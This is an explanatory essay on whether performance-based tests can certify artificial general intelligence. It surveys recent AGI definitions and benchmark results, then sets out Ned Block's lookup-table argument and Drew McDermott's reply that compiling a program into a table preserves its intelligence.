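# Can behavioural tests certify general intelligence, or must we inspect how answers are produced?

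## What performance-based definitions of general intelligence say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is competent across many kinds of cognitive task, as people are, whereas a chess program is competent at one. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line, but most of their definitions count a system as an AGI if it does well enough on a wide enough range of tasks. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces one popular version to the computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who described a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI more commercially, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Both definitions are performance-based because they specify what a system achieves but not how it achieves it.

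In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally agreed. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed and pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Some older definitions of AGI were met several years ago, as the journalist George Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, while others require faculties that today's systems still lack.

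An older objection applies to any definition based only on performance, wherever it sets the threshold. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some fixed length and only looks the replies up. It would converse as well as a person, so a definition that counts only performance would have to call it intelligent, but Block thought it plainly was not. How much this objection damages a definition depends on what its proponents think passing a test establishes, and they differ on that more than their similar wording suggests.

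### Turing's game, as a definition and as evidence

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question of whether machines can think, but declined to define "machine" or "think". He argued that settling their meaning by common usage would amount to something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game. In the original version, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the simpler version that most people call the Turing test, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart.

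A test can serve as a definition or as evidence, and a driving test serves as both. Passing it makes someone a qualified driver and is also evidence that they drive well. If a candidate turns out to have rehearsed the examiner's one route for a month, they are still qualified, but there is less reason to expect them to drive competently on other roads. Similarly, if intelligence is defined as passing Turing's test, later discoveries about how a machine works cannot reverse the verdict that it is intelligent, but they can if passing is treated as evidence.

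Turing's own text fits badly with the first reading, on which intelligence consists in passing the test. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and might therefore play the game poorly. He replied only that this need not trouble anyone if a machine did play it well. He therefore allowed that an intelligent machine could fail, which the first reading rules out. Block's table raises the converse problem of whether an unintelligent machine could pass, and Turing's remark does not settle that.

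### The Levels of AGI

Like Turing, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what a machine can do instead of whether it thinks, but they did not adopt his game as the test. They wrote that language models passed some versions of it by 2023, and that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. They still thought a machine's capabilities were easier to measure than whether it thinks, and more important for judging its effects. After reviewing nine existing definitions of AGI, they made "capabilities, not processes" the first of six principles for a good one. Under this principle, an AGI need not be conscious, or think or understand in a human-like way. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, lead author Meredith Ringel Morris called the question of how such systems reach their outputs scientifically important, and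 said the group had wanted to acknowledge the practical side of what was happening.

"Levels of AGI" classifies systems by generality and performance. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. Performance is how well it does those tasks compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults fluent in English.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
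|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator | Crowds of human workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
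| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system qualifies for a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Level 2, "Competent AGI", is closest to most older definitions.

Morris and colleagues did not supply a test, and they left open which tasks one should include and what share of them a system must pass. They guessed that the share should be very high, though probably not all, since people's abilities are uneven too. They wanted a "living" battery to which testers keep adding tasks. A tester can show that a system has not reached a level just by finding things that people can typically do and the system cannot. Passing the battery is less conclusive, because nobody can list every task. Morris and colleagues therefore proposed that a system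 should count as general for practical purposes if it passes most of the battery, including new tasks.

That concession matters even to someone who accepts that general intelligence is nothing more than broad performance, because testers only ever see a sample of that performance. They have to infer the full range of behaviour from the sample, and new evidence can overturn that inference. Block's objection concerns a different inference, from the full range of behaviour to intelligence, and it would remain even if testers could try everything.

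Morris and colleagues exclude processes from their definition, but this may be temporary. They allow in a footnote that interpretability, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its outputs, could one day yield process-based measures that future definitions might use.

### A score from 0 to 100%

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to supplying a test. It defines an AGI as a system at least as versatile and proficient at cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult, and it takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition. Psychologists built this theory from a century of factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and most major clinical intelligence tests now follow it. The paper derives ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10%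 of an overall score, and a score of 100% signifies AGI.

| Ability (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving novel problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
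| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each 10% is divided further. For example, on-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe), and one each for planning and adaptation. One example of an adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires the test-taker to infer an unstated sorting rule from simple feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, two out of four for induction and full marks for the rest, for a total of seven out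 of ten.

The scores date from October 2025 and are strikingly uneven. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for the kind of memory people use to recall the name of someone they met yesterday. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, concludes that systems this uneven do not pass where a definition demands parity across the whole profile, whatever their strengths. It also finds that the definition does not settle whether performance that depends on prompting is enough.

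Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of the total score, because a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory storage and would then suffer from something like amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the score, and they concede that equal weights are one reasonable choice among several. Their battery is a collection of task descriptions, with sample questions and some existing datasets as illustrations. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and two graders may well disagree.

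In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, forecast in Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a 50% chance that some system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that the latest models had made him more confident of this. GPT-5's 57% certainly doesn't indicate what current systems can do. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, according to figures collected by the AGI Society. It also did well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player must discover the goal as well as reach it, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. That looks close to the kind of adaptation on which GPT-5 scored zero. However,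 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, cautions that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is AGI.

Although Hendrycks and colleagues grade answers, some of their claims concern how answers are produced. They restrict on-the-spot reasoning to problems that nobody could solve by relying exclusively on previously learned habits and scripts, which is a condition on how the solver reaches the answer. They also warn of "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. A model that keeps a very long text in view can seem to have a lasting memory, and one that searches the web can seem to know things reliably. The result, in their view, is a brittle illusion of generality. If general intelligence were only a matter of performance, it is not obvious how good performance could create a mere illusion of it. But most of their case rests on a prediction that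 someone who defines general intelligence strictly by performance could accept, namely that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated material.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out to provide the measurements that the Levels of AGI lacked. Several people, including Morris and Legg, worked on both papers, and both focus on what a system can accomplish rather than how. The newer paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and inhibiting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the basic faculties.

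The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad suite of tasks, each aimed at a particular faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have been exposed to them before, and an independent party should audit the tasks and results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile rather than a single score. For example, a system might outperform most people at reasoning but few at social cognition.

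A system's rating can depend on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare it with adults skilled at the task, Hendrycks and colleagues with one idealised, highly proficient adult, and Burnell and colleagues with a cross-section of the educated population. A system that writes legal briefs better than most people with a school diploma may still write them worse than most lawyers, so it could score above the median on Burnell and colleagues' scheme but below it on Morris and colleagues'.

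Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems. They think existing benchmarks are not good enough to profile real ones, because the benchmarks leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and because many of the better tests are public. They are the most explicit of the three groups in treating results as evidence. They write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly does not match the generality of human intelligence, but that a system in the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew a conclusion.

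They recommend testing a system whole, with whatever tools it comes with, and admit the awkward result that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on its harness, the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone who defines intelligence by performance therefore has to specify whether they mean the performance of the model or of the model plus its adapter.

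This scheme also covers how answers are produced. Burnell and colleagues note that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, though a tester who sees only correct conclusions cannot always tell whether pattern matching or reasoning produced them. Their taxonomy of abilities includes generating internal thoughts, which they concede may be difficult or impossible to evaluate.

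### What "how answers are produced" can mean

People who complain that a test ignores how a machine produces its answers may be thinking of the machine's processing, its resources or its history. Suppose a pupil is asked for 17 times 23 and answers 391. The question about processing is whether the pupil multiplied the numbers or recalled a memorised product. The question about resources is whether the answer took a few seconds or needed an hour and a roomful of helpers. The question about history is whether the teacher had drilled the class on that exact problem.

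Block's argument is about processing, the route from question to answer at the time of answering. An early version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, gives a real example. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* explained that some models with a great deal of computing power could generate every possible answer and select the one that fitted best. The finished grid looks the same whether the model used brute force or grasped the rule.

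Resources are the storage, computing power, time and money a system needs. When OpenAI's model o3 attempted the same puzzles, their inventor François Chollet put the cost at about $30 a task in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. A correct grid earns the same mark in either mode. The newer schemes partly account for one resource, time. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed among their ten abilities, and Burnell and colleagues would measure it across all the faculties without treating it as a separate faculty.

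History covers the training data and design choices behind a system. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in Scientific American that the bar exam and similar tests cannot distinguish an AI that regurgitates its training data from one with flexible abilities. Her objection concerns both history and processing, which can vary independently. One pupil may recall the answer 391 because she worked it out herself last week, while another who has seen the sum many times may still multiply. Joscha Bach, a veteran of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. His standard concerns history and resources, and systems with many different kinds of processing could meet it or miss it.

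Resources, history and processing also need different kinds of inspection. An inspector can learn a good deal about a system's resources from a hardware inventory and an electricity bill, and about its history from training records, without looking inside the model while it runs. Inspecting its processing may require looking inside. Block's table is unusual in all three respects, since it retrieves ready-made replies, would need an enormous store to hold them, and contains only replies that someone else put there. Two people can therefore agree that the table is not intelligent but have quite different reasons.

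## Block's argument that a giant table of answers could pass any test

In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, briefly described a disadvantage of treating Turing's game as a definition of thinking. An engineer could in principle give a machine a "dictionary" with a response to every possible input, where the input includes everything said earlier in the conversation. The machine would only look up its replies. They wrote that it would surely satisfy the definition but would not fit "our usual intuitive concept of thinking". This was apparently the first sketch of the argument, according to Shieber (2006) in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*.

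Several philosophers later had the same idea. Ned Block described such a machine briefly in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) and built a full argument on it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He wanted to defend psychologism, the thesis that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it. On his version, two systems could be alike in everything they do, would do in other circumstances and are able to do, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, purely because they process information differently. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

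Block was arguing against behaviourists about intelligence, who hold that the right actual and possible behaviour is enough for intelligence. He thought the usual versions of their view had flaws that a behaviourist could fix, so he fixed them before attacking the view.

### Repairing behaviourism

The crudest behaviourist definition equates intelligence with passing Turing's test. Under this definition the test cannot be wrong, even if a machine fails for an irrelevant reason or passes by luck. Shieber (2007) points out in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that a machine typing at random has a minuscule chance of producing a perfectly good conversation. A behaviourist can allow for such luck by defining intelligence as a disposition to pass, which depends on what the system would do if someone tested it. A single pass or failure is then only evidence of the disposition.

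This definition still relies on a human judge, and whether a machine can think presumably does not depend on how easy people are to fool. Some judges may be too sharp, and recognise an intelligent machine by its machine-like style. Others are too gullible. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychiatrist by spotting keywords such as "father" and turning the user's "you" into "I". One version takes about 200 lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a later textbook chapter by Block, describes a 1991 contest at the Boston Computer Museum in which five of the ten judges took a version of ELIZA for a person.

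Asking the judge to rate the machine's intelligence instead would be circular, because the definition would use the notion it was meant to explain. So Block dropped the judge. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without begging the question, though he doubted that anyone could and called this an enormous concession to behaviourism. Intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is then the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". With that last phrase, a system can't qualify just because its questioner was unimaginative.

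By 1981 philosophers had three standard objections to behaviourist accounts of the mind, and Block thought them decisive for states such as pain and desire. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had made one of them, arguing that what people are disposed to do depends on their other mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream will take one only if they recognise it as ice cream, and perhaps not even then if they would owe the giver a favour. So any definition of the desire in terms of behaviour must also mention beliefs and other desires.

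Another objection involves perfect actors. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, imagined "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but have trained themselves never to wince or scream. After millions of years, even their newborns have this self-control. A perfect pretender could also scream while feeling nothing. Paralysed people and brains in vats could be in pain without any disposition to show it.

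These objections somewhat weaken the claim that intelligence is a disposition to reply sensibly, because they show that a system can be intelligent without that disposition. Programmers might give an intelligent machine the belief that acting intelligently is against its interests, and it would then have no disposition to reply sensibly. A paralysed philosopher has no disposition to reply at all. But the objections give no example of a system that has the disposition and is not intelligent. Someone who is not in pain can pretend to be, but it is much harder to see how something with no intelligence could perfectly pretend to have it, since working out what an intelligent being would say seems to take intelligence.

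Block repaired the damage by replacing "disposition" with "capacity". As a first approximation, each is a long list of conditional statements:

- **Disposition:** if input *i* occurs, the system produces output *o*.
- **Capacity:** if the system is in internal state *s* and input *i* occurs, it produces output *o*.

For a person, *s* would include suitable beliefs and desires and a working mouth or hand, while for a machine it might include only intact fuses. The paralysed philosopher, the machine with the odd belief and an intelligent actor who plays the fool all have the capacity, because they would reply sensibly if they were in the right state. The point about ice cream no longer matters, since beliefs and desires can stop someone from using a capacity without removing it.

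A strict behaviourist may dislike any mention of internal states, even in purely physiological terms. Block thought that if the new definition conceded too much to psychologism, that would help his argument, because he was about to argue that even the capacity to respond sensibly to everything is not enough for intelligence.

### The machine

Block starts with every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour or less. There are finitely many, because a keyboard has finitely many keys and typing speed is limited. A large and clever team, with plenty of time and money, keeps only the strings that read as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense. They can interpret "sense" loosely, so nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the judge asks for it. To make the replies convincing, the team imagines how one particular person would answer, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

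The machine uses the list as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

The machine repeats this search until the hour is up. It always finds a suitable string because the list contains every sensible conversation, including those in which the judge types gibberish.

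The other form of the machine uses a tree instead of a list. The team writes one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each thing the judge might type next, and so on. To keep the tree small, suppose the judge can type only "Explain general relativity" or "xyxyxy!" at each turn. A tree two turns deep contains six replies. Two of the replies below, about the professor and the weird messages, are Block's own.

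| What the judge has typed so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| Explain general relativity | Ask my nephew, he's the professor. |
| xyxyxy! | I think your keyboard is stuck, dear. |
| Explain general relativity; Explain general relativity | I've told you, ask my nephew. |
| Explain general relativity; xyxyxy! | My nephew warned me that you might type some weird messages. |
| xyxyxy!; Explain general relativity | You've fixed your keyboard! But I don't know any physics. |
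| xyxyxy!; xyxyxy! | It's still stuck. |

If the judge types gibberish twice, the machine only moves further down a branch, though it seems to remember the first time. A third turn needs eight more replies, for a total of 14. Listing the same three-turn conversations as separate strings would take 24 replies, because the list would repeat every shared beginning.

Either machine can reply sensibly to whatever the judge types for an hour, so it has the capacity that the repaired definition equates with intelligence. A longer test only requires longer strings. But Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and in the later chapter he compares it to a jukebox.

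A definition of general intelligence can demand more than typing. To extend his argument to all behaviour, Block needs there to be only finitely many things a being could sense in a finite time. One of his reasons, an empirical one, involves an imagined surface over your sense organs that rounds every stimulus, say from 0.111… units to 0.11. Block claims that if the rounding were fine enough, it would make no difference to your thought or behaviour.

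Block prefers a conceptual reason, which does not depend on human physiology. He imagines Martians with eyes like film cameras, which send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. If the Martians resembled us in every other way, their eyes would be no reason to deny that they were intelligent. But if each picture has *n* dots, there are only 2ⁿ possible pictures and 2ⁿᵏ possible sequences of *k* pictures. Programmers could in principle list all the sequences and store a suitable movement for each.

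Others have named the resulting robot Blockhead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes it as a creature that looks just like a human being but runs on a tree with a response to every input it can distinguish, at every stage of its life. Blockhead could get full marks on all the test batteries discussed so far. Even in the card-sorting test that Hendrycks and colleagues give as an example, the tester's feedback is just more input. For each series of right and wrong attempts, the tree stores the card that a person working out the sorting rule would choose next. Burnell and colleagues' precaution of keeping the tasks private would not help, because the tree already contains answers to tasks that nobody has written.

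### The argument step by step

The argument can be set out like this:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any input, then nothing could have that capacity and lack intelligence.
2. A lookup-table machine with that capacity is logically possible.
3. The machine would not be intelligent, because all it does is find its place in a list and copy out the next entry.
4. So intelligence is not the capacity to respond sensibly.
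5. A person with the same capacity is intelligent, and the person and the machine differ in how they process information.
6. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

Steps 1 to 4 refute the definition, and the last two turn the refutation into an argument for psychologism. For that argument, the machine and the person should match exactly in behaviour. Block admits that he has not quite shown that they could, since a machine that always responds sensibly may not respond as Aunt Bertha would. He suggests that the programmers could use a psychological or physiological theory of her to work out exactly what she would say.

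According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who thinks that passing the test logically guarantees intelligence has perhaps only two ways to resist Block's argument. They can deny that the machine is logically possible, although it seems conceivable, or they can insist that it is intelligent because it does process information, however inefficiently. The computer scientist Drew McDermott has disputed Block's verdict that the machine lacks intelligence. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), accepts the verdict but argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows this, not its processing.

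### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. He argues that whether the same is true of other machines people design depends on what the designers put in. If they gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents did to produce it. But when the table produces a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

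Block compares the table to a two-way radio, which also emits sensible replies that somebody else thought up. But the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question before answering, whereas the table's programmers finish their work before the judge types a word. The machine therefore has a capacity to reply that the radio lacks, so a behaviourist cannot dismiss the table as a trick that relies on a hidden person.

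In a footnote, Block says that an identical machine that came into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. His verdict therefore has to rest on the machine's processing alone, even though the discussion so far makes it sound as if its history is what disqualifies it. Readers who found the borrowed pun persuasive may not feel equally sure about the accidental machine.

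### Is he only redefining the word?

People ordinarily judge intelligence by what someone can do, so a critic may complain that Block is just giving the word a new meaning. Block answers with a story about Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, using a method he read about in a comic book. One grandmaster makes the opening move against Jones, who plays the same move against the other. Jones then copies the other's reply back into the first game, and so on, so that the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that this is a true story. Anyone who learns how Jones did it will stop thinking he is a genius, without changing what they mean by "genius".

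Putnam had made a similar point about diseases. After researchers found that a virus causes polio, doctors said some patients with all the symptoms but no virus had not had polio. It would be odd to say the doctors had redefined the word, since some of them had already suspected such cases. Block thinks "intelligence" may work the same way, with the usual outward signs as a guide to something underneath.

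Block is not sure what he would say if psychologists discovered that human beings are lookup tables. If "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, he would have to admit that his machine was intelligent. But he compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can agree that God would then exist without giving up atheism. Block sees no reason to take seriously the possibility that humans are lookup tables, because common sense and experimental psychology both count against it.

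The chess story proves less than it seems to, because a tester could expose Jones's inability to play good chess by making him play one grandmaster alone, while no further test would expose the table. A closer parallel is another of Block's examples, a person who understands only English but has memorised replies in Chinese. If they had memorised enough, no conversation would expose them, but it would still seem wrong to say they understood Chinese.

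Block's reply also defends only the ordinary concept of intelligence. Morris and colleagues use "AGI" as a technical term for a level of performance, so they could agree with Block that the table has no thought or reason and still classify it as an AGI. Block would accept that use of the term, but nobody could then infer from the label that a system thinks.

### Tests with no time limit

The table only covers conversations up to a fixed length, so its programmers have to know the maximum length of the test. A tester might hope to expose the machine by choosing the length at random. Block replies that people have limits too, since few could keep a conversation going for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred. If intelligence required passing tests of every length, no human would be intelligent. The programmers could also make the table's strings long enough for the machine to last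 as long as a typical person.

A more careful critic might say that people could keep conversing forever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, whereas the table could not. Block concedes that this is probably true. But to make this claim, the critic has to separate a person's ability to use language from their memory and motivation, and then ask how that ability would work if memory and motivation were unlimited. These are claims about mechanisms inside the person, so anyone who uses them to define intelligence has accepted psychologism.

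Block also tries to describe tables that never run out. If human memory can hold only two hundred years of conversation, say, the programmers might write strings that loop back to their beginnings after a thousand years, and no human judge would notice. Or they might keep adding to the strings during the test. Block maintains that the machine would still be the one responding, because the programmers never see what the judge types. But this case is less clear-cut than his original example, in which the programmers had gone home before the test began. He appeals again to the cosmic accident, saying it is logically possible for the strings to grow with nobody writing them.

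### How little the conclusion claims

Block begins his paper with an example to show that psychologism is not prejudice against minds unlike our own. Suppose we meet Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from ours, and psychologists from both planets then find that Martian minds work very differently. For example, one species might reason directly with sentences of its everyday language, while the other first translates them into an inner code that makes their logical structure plain. The translation takes extra effort but allows simpler rules of inference, so an engineer might reasonably choose either design. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent.

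Block's argument rules out at least one kind of processing, the table's, and leaves open how many others could produce intelligent behaviour. He says that the table lacks the necessary "richness", which perhaps has something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He admits, "I wish I could say more", but he doesn't think he has to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one.

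That is a fair way to refute a definition, but it gives an inspector little guidance. An inspector who finds only Block's table inside a machine can conclude that the machine isn't intelligent. If they find anything else, they have to decide whether the machine's processing is rich enough to count as intelligent, and Block offers no way to measure that.

Block's argument is difficult to extend beyond tables, as his own attempt shows. He describes a robot whose computer uses a full description of your psychology to calculate what you would say. He suggests that the robot arguably does not think but only simulates your thinking. Shieber finds this hard to distinguish in spirit from John Searle's much broader claim that no machine could be intelligent merely by manipulating symbols, and reports that Block later said his own suggestion went too far. The argument about the table requires only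 the possibility that a trivial manipulator of symbols could pass the test, so it does not depend on Searle's claim.

The argument also concerns only what is logically possible. Block accepts in his later chapter that the table is too big to exist, but he thinks this does not matter when the question is what a concept means. If intelligence were simply the ability to pass the test, an unintelligent machine that could pass would be impossible even under different laws of physics, just as a married bachelor would be.

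The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, accepts this reasoning about definitions but denies that it affects Turing. Block, and Shannon and McCarthy before him, showed that in some possible world a machine passes the test without thinking. That world is very different from ours, since its computers can store an astronomically large table and search it in a reasonable time. In Copeland's view, Turing never offered a definition, and to recommend his game as a practical test he needed to claim only that whatever passes it in the actual world thinks.

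## Replies that dispute what the table shows

Block's argument depends on the table clearly lacking intelligence even though it passes every test. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that almost everyone who hears the argument accepts it, and argues that they shouldn't. He thinks the table could be an intelligent program in an unusual form. Ben-Yami accepts that the table is unintelligent but rejects Block's explanation of why.

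### Three ground rules

McDermott begins with three rules about what the table may contain and where it may come from.

One rule is that the table must be exhaustive. Suppose the judge types, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." The table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Michio, Fred and every other name, with nearly identical replies in each. A programmer would be tempted to merge the branches by saving the name in one memory location and inserting it where needed, but McDermott forbids such shortcuts. Block had speculated that a few trees plus some of ELIZA's tricks might match an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things. But some programmers would call these tricks standard techniques, and nobody has shown that a program with enough of them to hold a conversation would still be trivial.

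Another rule forbids building the table by acting out all the possible conversations, which excludes Block's own story about the team of programmers. McDermott argues that if an actor sat at a keyboard and answered the judge as Aunt Bertha, everyone would call it cheating. Now suppose a crowd of actors works one turn ahead. Each actor records a reply to one remark the judge might type next, and the machine plays back the one that fits. The judge is still talking to actors, only with a delay. The crowd could work two turns ahead, then three, and eventually record the whole tree before the judge arrives. McDermott sees no point at which this stops being cheating, so he disqualifies the finished table too.

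Block could answer that his table differs from a two-way radio once the tree is complete. Actors who are only a few turns ahead still use the judge's earlier remarks to decide which branches to work on, but after the tree is complete they hear nothing from the judge. This difference matters less than it might seem, because Block and McDermott agree that the wit in such a table belongs to the actors.

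The remaining rule is to leave open the possibility that a program could accurately model a human mind, except perhaps for conscious experience. McDermott points out that anyone who rules this out does not need Block's table, since they already think no program could be intelligent. Block has little reason to object, because he allows that a machine could have intelligence of its own.

### Turning a program into a table

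Suppose someone has written a program that models Aunt Bertha and is as intelligent as she is. It runs in a loop, each time reading the judge's remark, working out a reply from its stored beliefs and updating those beliefs. McDermott proves that a series of mechanical rewrites would turn this program into Block's table. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, make smaller changes of the same kind. For example, they may "unroll" a loop by writing out several of its rounds in full, so that it runs faster.

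A program that plays noughts and crosses can show how this works. It plays crosses and follows three rules, in order:

1. Complete a line if possible.
2. Otherwise, block any line the opponent is about to complete.
3. Otherwise, take the free square with the lowest number.

Suppose the game has reached this position, with noughts to move. The numbers mark the free squares.

| X | X | O |
|---|---|---|
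| 4 | O | 6 |
| X | 8 | 9 |

McDermott's method turns the rest of the game into a table as follows:

1. **Branch on every possible input.** The opponent can play 4, 6, 8 or 9, so the compiler makes four copies of the program, one for each move.
2. **Do the calculations in advance.** If the opponent plays 4, the program has to block at 6. If the opponent plays anywhere else, the program wins at 4. The compiler replaces the calculations in each copy with the resulting move.
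3. **Repeat for the next turn.** Only the game that began with 4 is still going. The opponent can now play 8 or 9, and the program takes the other.
4. **Flatten the branches into one list.** Each entry gives the opponent's moves so far and the reply.
5. **Discard whatever no longer does any work.** Here, that means the board and all three rules.

| Opponent's moves so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
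| 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 (wins) |
| 8 | 4 (wins) |
| 9 | 4 (wins) |
| 4, then 8 | 9 (draws) |
| 4, then 9 | 8 (draws) |

For the Aunt Bertha program, the compiler must also draw any random numbers beforehand. It stores a time for each typed character, because Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. Compiling removes the record of her beliefs, as it removed the board. The program may start with a record that her husband's name is Herb. The finished table lacks that record, but the reply "Herb" appears in an enormous number of its entries.

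McDermott then asks when in this process the program stopped being intelligent. Its abilities never changed, and he finds no plausible cutoff. He concludes that if the program had beliefs, the table has them too, for the single hour it can last.

McDermott suspects that people resist this because they picture a clerk leafing through the table who plainly understands nothing. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine a person doing the job of one part of a computer and then credit the whole machine with that person's state of mind. The table can reply as if it remembers three arithmetic problems from earlier in the conversation, but never as if it remembers searching a table, just as people have no memory of sending signals between parts of the brain.

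McDermott's shorter argument concerns the tree form of the machine. A diagram of the tree shows which reply follows which remarks, but not how the machine gets from one to the other. A computer that runs for an hour can pass through only finitely many states, so someone could in principle draw such a tree for an intelligent program too. The diagram therefore doesn't show that the mechanism is trivial. McDermott accepts that this argument doesn't cover a machine that actually stores a list and searches it, which is why he also needs the rewrites.

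### Does unrolling preserve intelligence, or only its results?

Each rewrite preserves a program's meaning in the compiler's sense that the same inputs still produce the same outputs. But Block claims that two systems could match in this way and still differ in intelligence. The compiler's guarantee therefore can't settle the dispute, and McDermott has to rely on challenging others to find the step where intelligence disappears.

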